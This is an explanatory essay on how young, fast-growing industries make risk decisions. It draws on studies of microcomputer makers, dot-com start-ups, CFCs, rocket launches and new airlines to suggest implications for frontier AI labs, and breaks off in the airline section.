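# Risk decisions in fast-growing young industries and what they imply for frontier AI labs

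## What counts as a good risk decision in a young industry?

A risk decision is a choice about how much risk of serious harm to accept. A company makes one when it decides whether to release a product, delay it, test it further or drop it. Companies in young, fast-growing industries have to make these decisions before anyone has much experience with them. Researchers have studied how managers made decisions in several young industries, including microcomputers in the 1980s and internet start-ups in the 1990s. The companies now building the most capable AI models may be in a similar position.

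An industry counts as young and fast-growing when managers must make decisions quickly, with little experience to go on, while investors are investing heavily.

Researchers call a setting where decision-makers are short of time a high-velocity environment. Bourgeois and Eisenhardt introduced the idea in *Strategic Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments* (1988), a study of microcomputer makers. Demand, rivals and technology changed so fast in that market that information was often wrong, missing or out of date. Later researchers used the label loosely. In *A Multidimensional Conceptualization of Environmental Velocity* (2010), McCarthy, Lawrence and colleagues found that one study classed health care as high-velocity while another, by Judge and Miller in 1991, classed it as moderate. Judge and Miller also classed biotechnology as high-velocity, even though its products took ten to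 twenty years to develop. McCarthy and colleagues argue for judging the pace of demand, competition, technology and regulation separately, which seems right because a biotechnology firm's rivals can move quickly even when its own research is slow.

Inexperience affects both the company and the industry. New organisations fail more often than old ones, a pattern sociologists call the liability of newness. In a new industry, they also have no long record of other companies' accidents to consult. A hot market is a period when investors put unusually large sums into new companies, often before anyone knows which business plans work.

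None of these conditions has to make decisions worse. Haste can force a team to face a problem it would rather put off, and a rich company can afford to test more or to wait.

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Which models count as frontier changes as models improve. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the labs fund, defines a frontier model in *Our mission* as a general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead sets a fixed threshold. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, calls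 computing power a workable proxy but thinks that definitions will have to follow what the models can do.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Suppose a company faces a 5% chance of losing 100 and can remove that chance by paying 1. The expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so paying 1 saves 4 on average. Paying is the right decision, and it would still be right if the chance were only 2%. But in 95 cases out of 100 the loss would not have happened anyway, and a manager who skipped the payment would look shrewder than one who made it.

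Decision quality is how well a choice used the information and options available at the time, regardless of the outcome. Decision analysts consider this elementary, but other people tend to accept it in principle and then forget it once they know the result.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, showed that people rate the same decision lower when it turns out badly. They gave 20 students a list of 15 medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician goes ahead. The students rated the physician's thinking on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The odds were the same in both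 versions, and the students had every relevant fact that the physician had.

Across all the matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. Students rated the two versions equally in nearly half of the comparisons, perhaps because many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The sample was also small, at twenty students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer et al., 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

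Outcomes are still some evidence of whether a decision was good. An outsider who doesn't know what the managers knew has reason to suspect after an accident that they decided badly, and the results of a series of similar decisions give some indication of the odds. Baron and Hershey criticize people who already know the odds and still let the result influence their judgment of the decision.

### Business decisions and risk decisions

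Most research on decisions in fast-moving markets concerns business choices, such as which product to build, whether to form an alliance, and when to go public. Mistakes in these choices show up soon and hurt the company that made them. Gavilan Computer, for example, raised $31 million from venture capitalists but lost its technical lead through delay and indecision, and filed for bankruptcy in October 1984.

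*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) begins with Gavilan and then compares eight other microcomputer firms. Eisenhardt judged their performance by sales growth, profit and chief executives' ratings of their own companies from 0 to 10, and followed their results for about a year afterwards. In the earlier study, she and Bourgeois described the consequence of error in this industry as "involuntary exit", meaning the death of the firm. These measures suit a study of business strategy, but a firm could have scored well on all of them while selling a computer with a fault that would cause a fire in its fifth year.

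Errors in risk decisions can stay hidden for much longer. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came into wide use in refrigerators, foam and spray cans in the 1960s. They were stable and didn't harm the people who handled them, so manufacturers' usual checks showed no problem. But that stability also let them reach the stratosphere, where their chlorine destroys ozone. Scientists raised the alarm only after years of growing use, and governments took another 13 years to sign the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on these chemicals. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* treats even that as quick. Given what manufacturers knew in the 1960s, selling CFCs may have been a reasonable choice, but their decisions after the warning are much harder to defend.

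CFC makers suffered no more than anyone else from the damage to the ozone layer. A loss that falls on people who neither own nor manage the company responsible is an external harm. In the earlier example of a 5% chance of losing 100, if outsiders would bear 90 of the 100, the company's own expected loss drops from 5 to 0.5. Paying 1 to remove the danger is then a bad deal for the owners, although it is still as good a deal for everyone taken together. Managers can therefore judge a risk correctly and make a choice that is good for their shareholders but bad for the public.

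SB 53 indicates the scale of external harm that lawmakers have in mind for frontier labs. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. A model could contribute by, for example, giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Most of the victims would be strangers to the lab.

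Hidden errors also make it harder to learn from experience. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call a learning environment "kind" when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" when it is poor, misleading or missing. They describe a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. He made his diagnoses by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions always came true because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next, so his experience taught him to trust a method that was spreading typhoid.

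Sales figures are imperfect feedback, but they come often and bear on the decision. Rare disasters offer much less to learn from. A company that skips its precaution thirteen times, with an independent 5% chance of disaster each time, still has a slightly better than even chance of avoiding disaster (0.95^13 ≈ 0.51). James Reason's *In Search of Safety* argues that once accidents are rare in hazardous industries such as aviation and nuclear power, two organisations with equally clean records can differ greatly in vulnerability without knowing it. Years without accidents make things worse, because managers "forget to be afraid" and shift resources from protection back to production. Reason advises regularly inspecting what managers can control, such as design, maintenance and training, instead of waiting for an accident.

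This is why a practice that improves business decisions doesn't necessarily improve risk decisions. One of Eisenhardt's explanations for the success of fast deciders is that executives learn by deciding, so those who make few decisions learn little. That works when executives can tell from the market within months whether a choice was sound. If the consequences take ten years to appear, or appear in the lives of people whom the company never meets, its managers may learn no more from ten quick decisions than from one slow one. Some good habits could well carry over, and planning for the worst case ought to help with both kinds of decision. But a rise in sales isn't evidence that such planning has reduced the danger to outsiders, so somebody has to measure that danger.

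### Three weaknesses in the evidence

Nearly all the evidence about earlier young industries comes from people looking back at them, and hindsight distorts their judgement. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of events and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Those who knew what had happened gave that outcome a higher probability than those who did not, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Later attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists a successful one from 2021 with 890 people and a fairly large effect (0.60 standard deviations), and two failures from 2024 and 2025. We therefore can't assume that hindsight distorts every judgement to the same degree.

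Many internet start-ups followed a strategy called "Get Big Fast", which meant spending heavily to gain market share before rivals did and worrying about profit later. For most of them it was a mistake. Today that looks obvious, but Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) argue in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era* that nobody could have known until early 2000 whether the strategy was generally sound. The management scholar Jerker Denrell told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that people call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly, even when the behaviour was essentially the same.

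A separate weakness is that researchers often see only some of the companies. Denrell (2003) points out in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* that the organisations available for study at any moment are the survivors, and that books and the business press favour the successful ones among them. Using the earlier numbers, suppose that 100 companies each pay 1 to remove a 5% chance of losing 100, that another 100 refuse, and that the loss puts a company out of business. On average, five of those that refused will disappear. Anyone who then compares the survivors will find 100 companies that are each poorer by 1 and 95 that have lost nothing. Refusing to pay will look like the better policy because the comparison leaves out the five companies that failed.

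Studying only famous failures leads to the opposite mistake, overestimating how many companies failed. People typically guess that 90% of dot-coms failed, according to VentureBeat. Goldfarb and colleagues instead studied business plans that start-ups had sent to a single venture capital firm between 1998 and 2002, whether or not the start-ups ever raised money, and tracked the companies through 2004. The Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Research Sheds New Light on Dot-com Bust* (2006) reports that 48% survived for five years, a rate as good as or better than in the early years of the car, tyre, television and penicillin industries. The popular picture of near-total collapse was wrong, although investors still lost enormous sums and a company can survive without doing well.

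Histories of disaster need the same caution. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) adds to a series of case histories of health and environmental hazards, in many of which people ignored clear evidence of harm. Such cases are very useful for learning how warnings come to be ignored, but they can't show how often similar warnings turned out to be false alarms. A company deciding whether to stop a project needs to know that too.

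The remaining weakness is confusing fraud with poor judgement. A firm that secretly spends its customers' deposits and a firm that honestly underestimates a danger can both go bankrupt with similar losses. If a study treats both as bad risk management, its lessons will fit neither. FTX, a crypto exchange whose founder a jury convicted of fraud in 2023, is the obvious example. Better forecasts and wider advice can help an honest team that has misread the odds, but they do little about managers who knowingly conceal the facts. Outside audits and separate customer accounts are more useful against such managers.

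The possibility of fraud can also justify giving outcomes more weight. Baron and Hershey accept that judging by results can be reasonable when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew, since the result may be the only reliable evidence. SB 53 similarly distinguishes deception from honest error. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. The two can be hard to separate in a real case, because a manager may honestly misjudge a danger and later lie about it.

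## Do fast decisions have to be worse decisions?

Laboratory research largely supports the common expectation that hurried decisions are worse. *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity*, a review of research on groups, finds that time pressure generally impairs performance because people explore less and fall back on familiar methods. But experimenters usually impose the time limit, whereas managers can reorganise their work so that good decisions take less time. *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (2017) points out that researchers have paid little attention to managers under time pressure. The best-known field study of a fast-moving industry found that the quickest teams used more information than the slow ones and ran more successful companies.

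### Eight microcomputer makers

Eisenhardt carried out that study in 1984 and 1985, when IBM had recently entered the microcomputer market and demand was growing at double-digit rates. The eight firms, to which she gave false names, had between 50 and 500 employees. Her team interviewed every member of each firm's top management, typically for 90 minutes to two hours. They asked about events more than opinions, such as when something first became an issue and what the person did.

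They then reconstructed one or two major decisions at each firm. Eisenhardt started the clock at the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, and stopped it when the firm committed itself to act. She reports an average of 2.8 months at the four fast firms and 14 months at the four slow ones. (The ten durations she lists separately average 2.4 and 12 months, but the slow firms still took five times as long.)

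| Firm | Decision | Months | The following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zap | Form an alliance or go public? | 3 | Sales up 50%, shares sold to the public |
| Forefront | Develop a new product? | 2 | Sales tripled, 9% profit |
| Promise | Change strategy? | 4 | Sales up 500%, smaller losses |
| Triumph | Change strategy? Which product next? | 1.5 each | Sales up 50%, broke even |
| Omicron | Change strategy? To what? | 12 and 6 | New chief executive, sales up 50%, 5.9% profit |
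| Neutron | Form an alliance? | 12 | Bankrupt |
| Alpha | Build an IBM-compatible product? | 12 | Sales down 1%, 3.5% profit |
| Presidential | Develop a new product? | 18 | Sales down 30%, continued losses |

### How the fast teams saved time

Earlier theorists had assumed that executives decide quickly by using little information, considering few options and leaving the choice to a powerful boss. Eisenhardt found little sign of this. Alpha's chief executive, for example, worked alone on his new product and took a year over it.

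The fast teams tracked orders, cash, stock, engineering milestones and rivals' moves daily or weekly. They averaged 2.5 regular operations meetings a week, compared with one at the slow firms. At Zap, cash projections showed a coming shortage, which prompted the decision about an alliance. Managers with current figures notice problems earlier. Eisenhardt also suggests that constant exposure to the figures builds their intuition, and that reviewing them together gives the team practice at responding as a group. Long-range forecasts brought no such benefit. Omicron's executives spent about six months predicting technical trends but still made decisions slowly.

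Fast teams also compared several options at once. Zap considered an alliance, a share offering, bank loans and more venture capital, and negotiated with several possible partners at the same time. When its favourite partner withdrew, the president quickly made a deal with the next one. Presidential spent nine months on a single option, and when that collapsed it took another five months to find a replacement. Executives can judge an option more easily when they can compare it with others, and they become less attached to any one of them. They save time by analysing several options briefly instead of one at length.

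Every fast chief executive consulted the whole team but relied most on one or two experienced advisers, whom Eisenhardt calls counsellors. A counsellor can test ideas quickly and relate an unfamiliar choice to past experience, which makes acting less frightening. Many counsellors were old colleagues with no further career ambitions, so the chief executive could speak frankly to them. Triumph's new chief executive found nobody like that on his team, so he hired a 55-year-old consultant who had run two companies and whom he had known for about 15 years. But one of Omicron's two counsellors was 32 and the youngest executive in the firm.

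Eisenhardt found no link between a team's speed and how much it disagreed, but the way it ended arguments did matter. Fast teams tried to reach agreement, and if they failed, the chief executive chose, often together with the executive whose department was most affected. One manager called this "consensus with qualification". At Forefront, some executives wanted a new product to answer a rival, some feared it would take engineers away from a more innovative one, and others preferred to extend an existing product. After they had argued over several meetings, the chief executive decided, although some executives still disagreed. Most executives wanted to be heard but didn't particularly want to make decisions outside their own area. Presidential insisted on full consensus, which gave everyone a veto, and its dispute ended only when several opponents left the firm.

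The remaining habit was to tie each big decision to other decisions and to budgets and schedules. In six weeks Triumph chose a strategy, specified a new product, scheduled three releases and rebudgeted the whole firm. Omicron took 18 months to choose a strategy and had still not changed its budgets. Working out the details shows whether an option is feasible and gives people the confidence to act. Triumph's executives also planned for the worst outcome of each major decision, which one of them called "knowing your way out of each decision".

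The slow teams did not use their extra months to be careful. Alpha and Omicron both delayed for months and then made snap decisions. With an annual meeting less than a month away, Alpha's team rejected the product its chief executive had been working on, and he promptly chose another that nobody had seriously analysed. Omicron's chief executive, under pressure from his board, picked a strategy he had never discussed within the firm.

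### How much eight firms can show

The fast teams tended to have all five habits together, so we can't tell from the study which of them mattered. Eisenhardt also checked her conclusions against the same eight firms she drew them from.

A bigger problem is that success may have made the decisions faster. Sales were already rising at all four fast firms in 1984, and were flat or falling at the slow ones. A growing company has more money and fewer painful choices, so its executives have less to argue about. Omicron's results improved after a new chief executive sped up its decisions, which is some evidence against this explanation, but he changed other things too. Eisenhardt calls the evidence on performance "tenuous" and warns that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive might be fatal. Her earlier study with Bourgeois also linked speed to success, but it covered only four firms from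 the same industry and was part of the same research programme.

Larger studies support part of Eisenhardt's conclusion. Judge and Miller found in 1991 that faster decisions went with better performance in high-velocity environments but not in slower ones. Kownatzki, Walter and colleagues report in *Corporate Control and the Speed of Strategic Business Unit Decision Making* that decision speed accounted for nearly 38% of the variance in sales growth and over 42% of the variance in profitability among Judge and Miller's new biotechnology firms. Judge and Miller also found that fast deciders in every kind of industry compared many options at once, which independently supports one of her explanations.

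*Strategic decision speed and firm performance* (Baum and Wally, 2003) found that fast decisions predicted later growth and profit, using data collected from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000. The study measured speed before performance, which makes it less likely that success led to the fast decisions, although a firm that was already doing well may have continued to do well for other reasons. Most of the years studied were boom years, when money was easy to raise.

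*Managerial Determinants of Decision Speed in New Ventures* (Forbes, 2005) studied 98 internet start-ups and found that older founders and those who had started companies before made faster decisions. But Kownatzki and colleagues note that the faster start-ups were also later more likely to close. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that faster is better. Closing isn't always a mistake, though, because a quick team may also be quicker to abandon a hopeless business.

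### When speed helps and when it hurts

In *Deciding Fast*, Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2020) tried to explain why these findings conflict. They sent questionnaires to two senior managers at each of 236 British firms and received both responses from 117. One manager described a recent strategic decision, how quickly the firm had made it and what its market was like. The other rated how well the decision had turned out. Using separate managers stops one person's general satisfaction with the firm from affecting both sets of answers.

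Speed alone explained only about 1% of the variance in the ratings, but its effect depended on the market. In fast-changing markets, faster decisions got clearly better ratings where firms had plenty of resources and opportunities, but worse ratings where a false step could ruin the firm. The harmful effect is less certain, but chance alone would produce one that strong only about 3 times in 100.

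Shepherd and colleagues suggest two reasons. A firm with plenty of resources can use some of them to correct a mistake, and its rivals have enough opportunities of their own that they don't challenge its lead for a while. In a hostile market, rivals soon copy whoever moves first, and a firm that has wasted its money may not get another chance.

The same survey suggests that managers can be thorough without deciding more slowly. How thoroughly they gathered and analysed information had almost no correlation with how fast they decided (0.01, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so some firms were evidently both quick and thorough, and others were neither. Thoroughness was correlated with better ratings (0.35).

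Shepherd and colleagues, however, use "decision quality" in a somewhat different sense from the one used here. They asked managers who already knew the result how far each decision had met its aims and helped the firm. The outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found could easily affect such ratings. The survey also left out firms with fewer than 50 employees, and therefore most start-ups. Because it covered each firm only once, it can't establish that speed caused the better or worse results.

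### The speed trap

*The speed trap* (Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning, 2002) shows how the pursuit of speed can go wrong inside a single company, based on 19 months of observation at an internet start-up. The company was almost certainly Versity.com, where Perlow spent 19 months and whose story she tells in *When You Say Yes But Mean No*. Four University of Michigan students founded Versity to offer free lecture notes online, and planned to earn money from advertisers who wanted to reach students. Perlow took about ten thousand pages of notes and did hundreds of interviews, and people often told her things they would not tell each other.

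Perlow and colleagues argue that a company's past emphasis on speed can itself create a need for speed, adding to the pressure from rivals and technology that managers usually recognise. They call this a speed trap. They analysed it with causal loop diagrams, in which arrows show how a change in one thing raises or lowers another. If the arrows form a loop and each step adds to the pressure, the loop keeps strengthening itself.

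The pressure at Versity grew as the company expanded. The founders raised $875,000 from relatives and private investors, recruited note takers at many universities and hired six more staff within a few months, according to Harvard Gazette's *In business, silence is not golden* (2003). They then took venture capital, which brought a team of professional managers and a move to Silicon Valley. The company now had more work to coordinate, and its leaders no longer agreed on its purpose.

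The founders thought their customers were students, but the new managers increasingly wanted to serve professors. Two months after joining, the chief executive, Peter, held a meeting to get everyone to agree on a direction. The two groups needed each other and felt they had no time to waste, so nobody raised this disagreement. After nine hours, they took turns praising how much they agreed. The next night, one of the founders told the other three that the meeting had been a waste.

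Each group then went ahead with its own plan, although Versity had too few people and too little money for both. In Perlow's account, people who suppress disagreements to save time create problems that take time to fix. The extra work makes everyone feel more rushed, so they are even more likely to keep quiet about the next disagreement. Versity later bought a competitor and then sold itself to another company. The founders distrusted Peter's motives for the sale but never told him. Versity was bankrupt within nine months of the meeting.

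An invented example shows when such a loop gets out of control. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for decisions and normally faces ten, each of which takes 4 hours to argue out properly. Skipping the argument saves 2 hours but causes 3 hours of repairs the following week. One week brings twelve decisions, which would take 48 hours, so the team skips four arguments. The next week it has 12 hours of repairs on top of the usual 40 and has to skip six. The week after that it skips nine, and then it can't keep up even if it skips every argument. If each skipped argument caused only 1 hour of repairs, the number skipped would fall from four to two to one, and the team would recover. So cutting a discussion short is not always harmful, but the team falls further behind each week if the repairs take more time than it saved.

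Versity is only one company, and it went bankrupt as the dot-com bubble burst. Perlow told the Harvard Gazette that silence was unlikely to be the only cause. She recognised how destructive the silence had been only when she looked back over her notes, after she knew the company had failed. But she took the notes before the bankruptcy, so hindsight can't have changed what people told her.

### Hurrying without deciding

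By Eisenhardt's measure, Versity was slow to decide its most important question. She counts a decision as made when a firm commits to a choice, and Versity never committed to either students or professors. Its leaders were always in a hurry, but in this respect they resembled her slow teams.

The sharpest contrast is with Forefront, where executives were just as divided about their new product but said so. Everyone knew that the chief executive would decide if they couldn't agree. That made it safe to disagree, because an argument could delay the decision only so long. At Versity, an open argument might have gone on indefinitely or split the company, so keeping quiet looked faster.

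Versity also lacked useful versions of the other habits. It pursued two strategies at once but never compared them to choose one. An experienced adviser helps only if people are frank with each other. Versity's new managers had sat through many such meetings and knew that this one had achieved nothing, but they didn't tell the founders.

The market may also explain part of the difference. Shepherd and colleagues found that speed helps when money is plentiful and hurts when it is running out. Versity grew up in the first kind of market and failed in the second, but a single case can't show how much of the failure came from the market and how much from the silence. *Fast and high quality decision making* observes that researchers still have only a limited account of how firms manage to decide both quickly and well.

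### Fast decisions about serious harm

Like Eisenhardt's study, the larger studies measured success for the firm, and none of them counted injuries or losses to outsiders. Whether a fast decision can be as good as a slower one for everyone else depends on which habits still work when the danger is hidden or falls on other people.

Comparing several options should still help. A team that has seriously considered a delay or a limited release alongside a full launch has an alternative ready when a test goes badly. Worst-case planning should help too, unless the harm is impossible to recover from.

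Current information is a less reliable guide to a hazard that develops slowly, such as CFCs, and the forecasts that the fast teams didn't use may be the best information available. Counsellors' advice is limited too, because in a new industry nobody may have seen the danger before.

The rule for settling disagreements is the most doubtful of the five. It ensures that the person who is worried about safety is heard, whereas at Versity, Peter never fully expressed his concerns about the ethics of the core business. But the rule also lets the chief executive overrule that person, even when outsiders would bear most of the loss. The veto that paralysed Presidential might be justified before a launch that could kill people, even though it would also delay some safe products.

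Some evidence suggests that haste makes people care less about others. Porchlight's extract from *The Friction Project*, a management book, describes an experiment in which 717 Americans played a franchise manager after reading a mission statement that stressed either urgent action or careful thought. The urgent version quadrupled the odds of unethical choices, such as rejecting a 61-year-old job applicant because of age. If 10% of people would otherwise make such a choice, that would raise the share to about 31%. The participants were only playing a role, but this is a rare study that measured harm to someone outside the decision. *Personal and Structural Determinants of the Pace of Strategic Decision-Making* (Wally and Baum, 1994) found that, across 151 firms, chief executives who tolerated more risk made faster decisions. A company that promotes people for being quick may therefore end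 up with leaders who accept more risk, even if speed itself does no harm.

Slow decisions have dangers too. A team that can't reach a decision will also be slow to withdraw a dangerous product. And if it puts off deciding which test results would stop a launch, it will probably have to decide in the last week, when stopping is hardest, as Alpha and Omicron did. Rules from above don't always slow a company down, either. Kownatzki and colleagues studied business units in five international corporations and found that the units decided faster when headquarters set goals and controlled how decisions were made, but more slowly when headquarters imposed the strategy itself.

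Deciding quickly is also different from testing quickly. Eisenhardt measured how long executives took to commit to a decision, not how long engineers took to find out whether something was safe. A company can decide within two weeks that its product needs another year of testing. If an AI lab shortens its safety tests to meet a launch date, it gives up information to save time, whereas Eisenhardt's fast teams succeeded while using more information than their slower rivals.

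## What does inexperience do to judgement of risk, and does early structure help?

Eisenhardt's fast teams relied on experienced advisers. A young company has fewer such people, and its staff are still learning to work together. It also has few past launches or accidents from which to judge how dangerous its product is. Hiring and better organisation can help with the first two problems. The shortage of past events takes longer to overcome, partly because the record grows only as the company launches more.

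### The liability of newness

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe coined the phrase "liability of newness" in 1965. A new employee at an established firm usually takes over a job that somebody else has already worked out, while people in a new firm have to invent their jobs as they do them. Stinchcombe wrote that this has "high costs in time, worry, conflict, and temporary inefficiency" (quoted in the blog post *Liability of Newness*). He thought the problem was especially serious for new types of organisation, which can't easily hire people who have done the same job elsewhere.

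New organisations also lack routines, which are settled ways of doing recurring work. If there is no routine for reporting faults, an engineer who notices one has to find out whom to tell, and that person has to work out what to do. Ruef (2002), in *Unpacking the Liability of Aging*, points out that procedures and trust take time to develop and that the technology may be unproven.

Another of Stinchcombe's reasons is that people in new organisations have to depend on strangers. Aldrich and Yang (2012) put this near the top of their list in *What Did Stinchcombe Really Mean*. A manager who met an engineer last month can't tell, as one who had worked with her for ten years could, whether the engineer's "it's probably fine" means that she has checked.

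Rapid growth prolongs these problems. If a company's headcount multiplies by g in a year and nobody leaves, 1/g of the employees at the end of the year were there at the start, so the share with less than a year's tenure is 1 − 1/g. That is 50% if the company doubles and 67% if it triples. Departures raise the share. If a company doubles while a fifth of its original staff leave, 60% of its employees will be new.

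Fast growth disrupts working relationships even more. If a company doubles in a year and nobody leaves, the chance that two randomly chosen employees were both there a year earlier is about 1/g², or 25%. If it triples, the chance is 11%. A company that keeps growing this fast, as some AI labs have, stays new in Stinchcombe's sense long after its founding. But the formula measures only time at the company, and some newcomers may have decades of experience in the same trade.

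Researchers disagree about when new organisations are most likely to fail. Some think the risk is low at first, because founders start with savings and goodwill, and rises only as these run out, a pattern sociologists call the liability of adolescence. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The liability of newness" revisited*, suspected that earlier studies had missed the riskiest period because they used official registers, which leave out ventures that collapse before registering.

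The study used a survey that screened 31,845 Americans in 2005 to find people who were just starting a business, then followed 1,030 of their ventures until 2011. The risk of closing began at about 3.1% a month and had halved by the 40th month. There was no sign of a honeymoon, an early period in which few ventures close. At the starting rate, 31% of ventures would close within a year. About half of the 1,030 closed during the study.

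These were mostly very small businesses, and more than half had a single owner. Ruef notes that other studies have found organisations become more likely to close as they age, because they accumulate rules or fail to adapt to change. A high closure rate also isn't evidence that new companies misjudge danger, since many close for lack of money without having hurt anyone.

### How little a clean record shows

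Suppose each launch of a product carries an independent 2% chance of serious failure. Twenty launches will all go well 67% of the time (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67), and after such a run the managers may feel they know what they are doing. But if the chance of failure were 10%, all twenty would still go well 12% of the time.

At a failure rate of p, the chance of 20 clean launches is (1 − p)^20, which equals 5% when p ≈ 0.14. The managers can therefore rule out failure rates above about 14% with 95% confidence. (A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of launches, which here gives 15%.) They would need 149 clean launches to rule out rates above 2%, and about 3,000 to rule out rates above one in a thousand.

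This calculation assumes every launch is like the one before. A growing company keeps changing its product, staff and customers, so its early launches are even weaker evidence about the next one.

Companies can learn faster by pooling their records. If eight companies have each had 20 launches without a failure, they have 160 between them, enough to rule out failure rates above about 2%. Pooling works only if their products are similar and they report failures honestly.

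Kinds of danger that nobody has yet seen are even harder to estimate. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, studied the probability that the next event will be of a type not yet on record. They proved that nobody can reliably estimate this probability, relative to its true size, without further assumptions about how the risks are distributed. Relative size matters because one in a thousand and one in a million are both close to zero, but the first is a thousand times as likely. A company has to base those assumptions on something other than its own record, such as the physics of the product or how similar products have failed. Experienced people are useful partly because they know more about these things.

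Organisations can also learn more from the few events they have. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways to do this. An organisation can study a single event in great detail and from several points of view, or it can treat imagined events and events that nearly happened as a kind of experience.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If near misses were ten times as common as serious failures in the example above, each launch would have a 20% chance of producing one. The company would have about a 1% chance of seeing none in 20 launches, so it would almost certainly have at least one to investigate.

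But near misses are ambiguous. When a pilot narrowly avoids another aircraft, one colleague may conclude that the airspace is dangerous and another that the pilots are good at avoiding collisions. March and colleagues note that organisations have to balance agreeing on what an event meant against interpreting it correctly. People who barely know each other may settle for a comfortable explanation, as Versity's leaders settled for a comfortable agreement.

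### Learning from rocket failures

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn*, found that organisations that launched vehicles into orbit between 1957 and 2004 learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. They estimated separately how past successes and past failures affected later performance. How well organisations learned also depended on the size of the failure and on how much experience they already had.

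Part of the explanation may be that few organisations investigate their successes as thoroughly as their failures. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews within months, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

A failure is also stronger evidence than a success when failures are rare. Suppose engineers think a rocket's failure rate is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. One success raises their confidence in the 2% rate from 50% to only 55%, because a success is only slightly more likely at that rate (98% against 80%). One failure raises their confidence in the 20% rate from 50% to 91%, because a failure is ten times as likely at that rate. They would then need 12 successes in a row before the 2% rate looked more likely.

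Organizations can learn from a failure only if they notice it. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes spaceflight as an arena where failures are "high profile and hard to conceal". The makers of CFCs had no such visible sign of harm for years. When the harm is external, people outside the organization suffer it before the organization learns from it. Madsen and Desai's finding that organizations learn more from failure therefore supports investigating every failure thoroughly, but is a poor reason to wait for one.

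### New airlines and ValuJet

Airlines provide more direct evidence about harm to outsiders, because regulators record accidents as well as bankruptcies. Many new carriers started after the United States deregulated the industry in 1978. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, compared 79 airlines that had been flying for five years or less with established ones, based on scheduled flights from 1990 to 1994.

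GAO used three measures. Accidents involved death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. Incidents were less serious events that affected or could have affected safety, such as engine malfunctions. Enforcement actions were cases that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened over apparent violations of its rules. The rates below are per 100,000 departures. "Large" airlines flew aircraft that had more than 30 seats or could carry more than 7,500 pounds.

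| | New large | Established large | New commuter | Established commuter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Incidents | 11.5 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Enforcement actions | 64.3 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Departures per FAA inspection | 20.3 | 65.5 | 113.1 | 107.8 |

New airlines as a group had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 0.36 for established airlines, but the new airlines' rate is based on only 13 accidents. At the established rate they would have had about eight, and chance alone would produce 13 or more about one time in 18. The rate of 1.35 for new large airlines appears to come from just four accidents in roughly 296,000 departures. Even if those airlines had had no accidents, their record would have ruled out only rates above about 1 per 100,000, three times the established airlines' rate. Five years of flying by 29 new airlines was therefore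 too little to show, from accidents alone, that they were as safe as established ones.

Incidents are more informative because there were more of them. New airlines had 176 incidents, and their rate was 52% higher than that of established airlines. New commuter airlines had about the same incident rate as established ones in their first year and twice the established rate in their third, after which their rate fell. Among new large airlines, the second-year rate was over three times the first-year rate. If inexperience alone were to blame, the first year should have been the worst.

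FAA officials told GAO they did not know the reason, but suggested that fleets had expanded faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain aircraft. This explanation fits the timing well, but GAO didn't test it. Other possible explanations are a shortage of money and reliance on outside maintenance contractors.

The enforcement figures require more caution because the FAA inspected new large airlines about three times as often as established ones, so it had more chances to catch them breaking rules. Ten airlines also accounted for 141 of the 190 enforcement actions against new large carriers, while more than half of all the new airlines had no incidents. GAO said it would be wrong to conclude from its figures that new airlines were unsafe. The figures do show that some new airlines handled their early years much better than others.

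ValuJet was one of those that handled them badly. It began flying in October 1993 with 2 aircraft and had 47 about two years later. If its staff had grown in proportion to its fleet, about 96% of them would have worked there for less than two years, though many could have come from other airlines.

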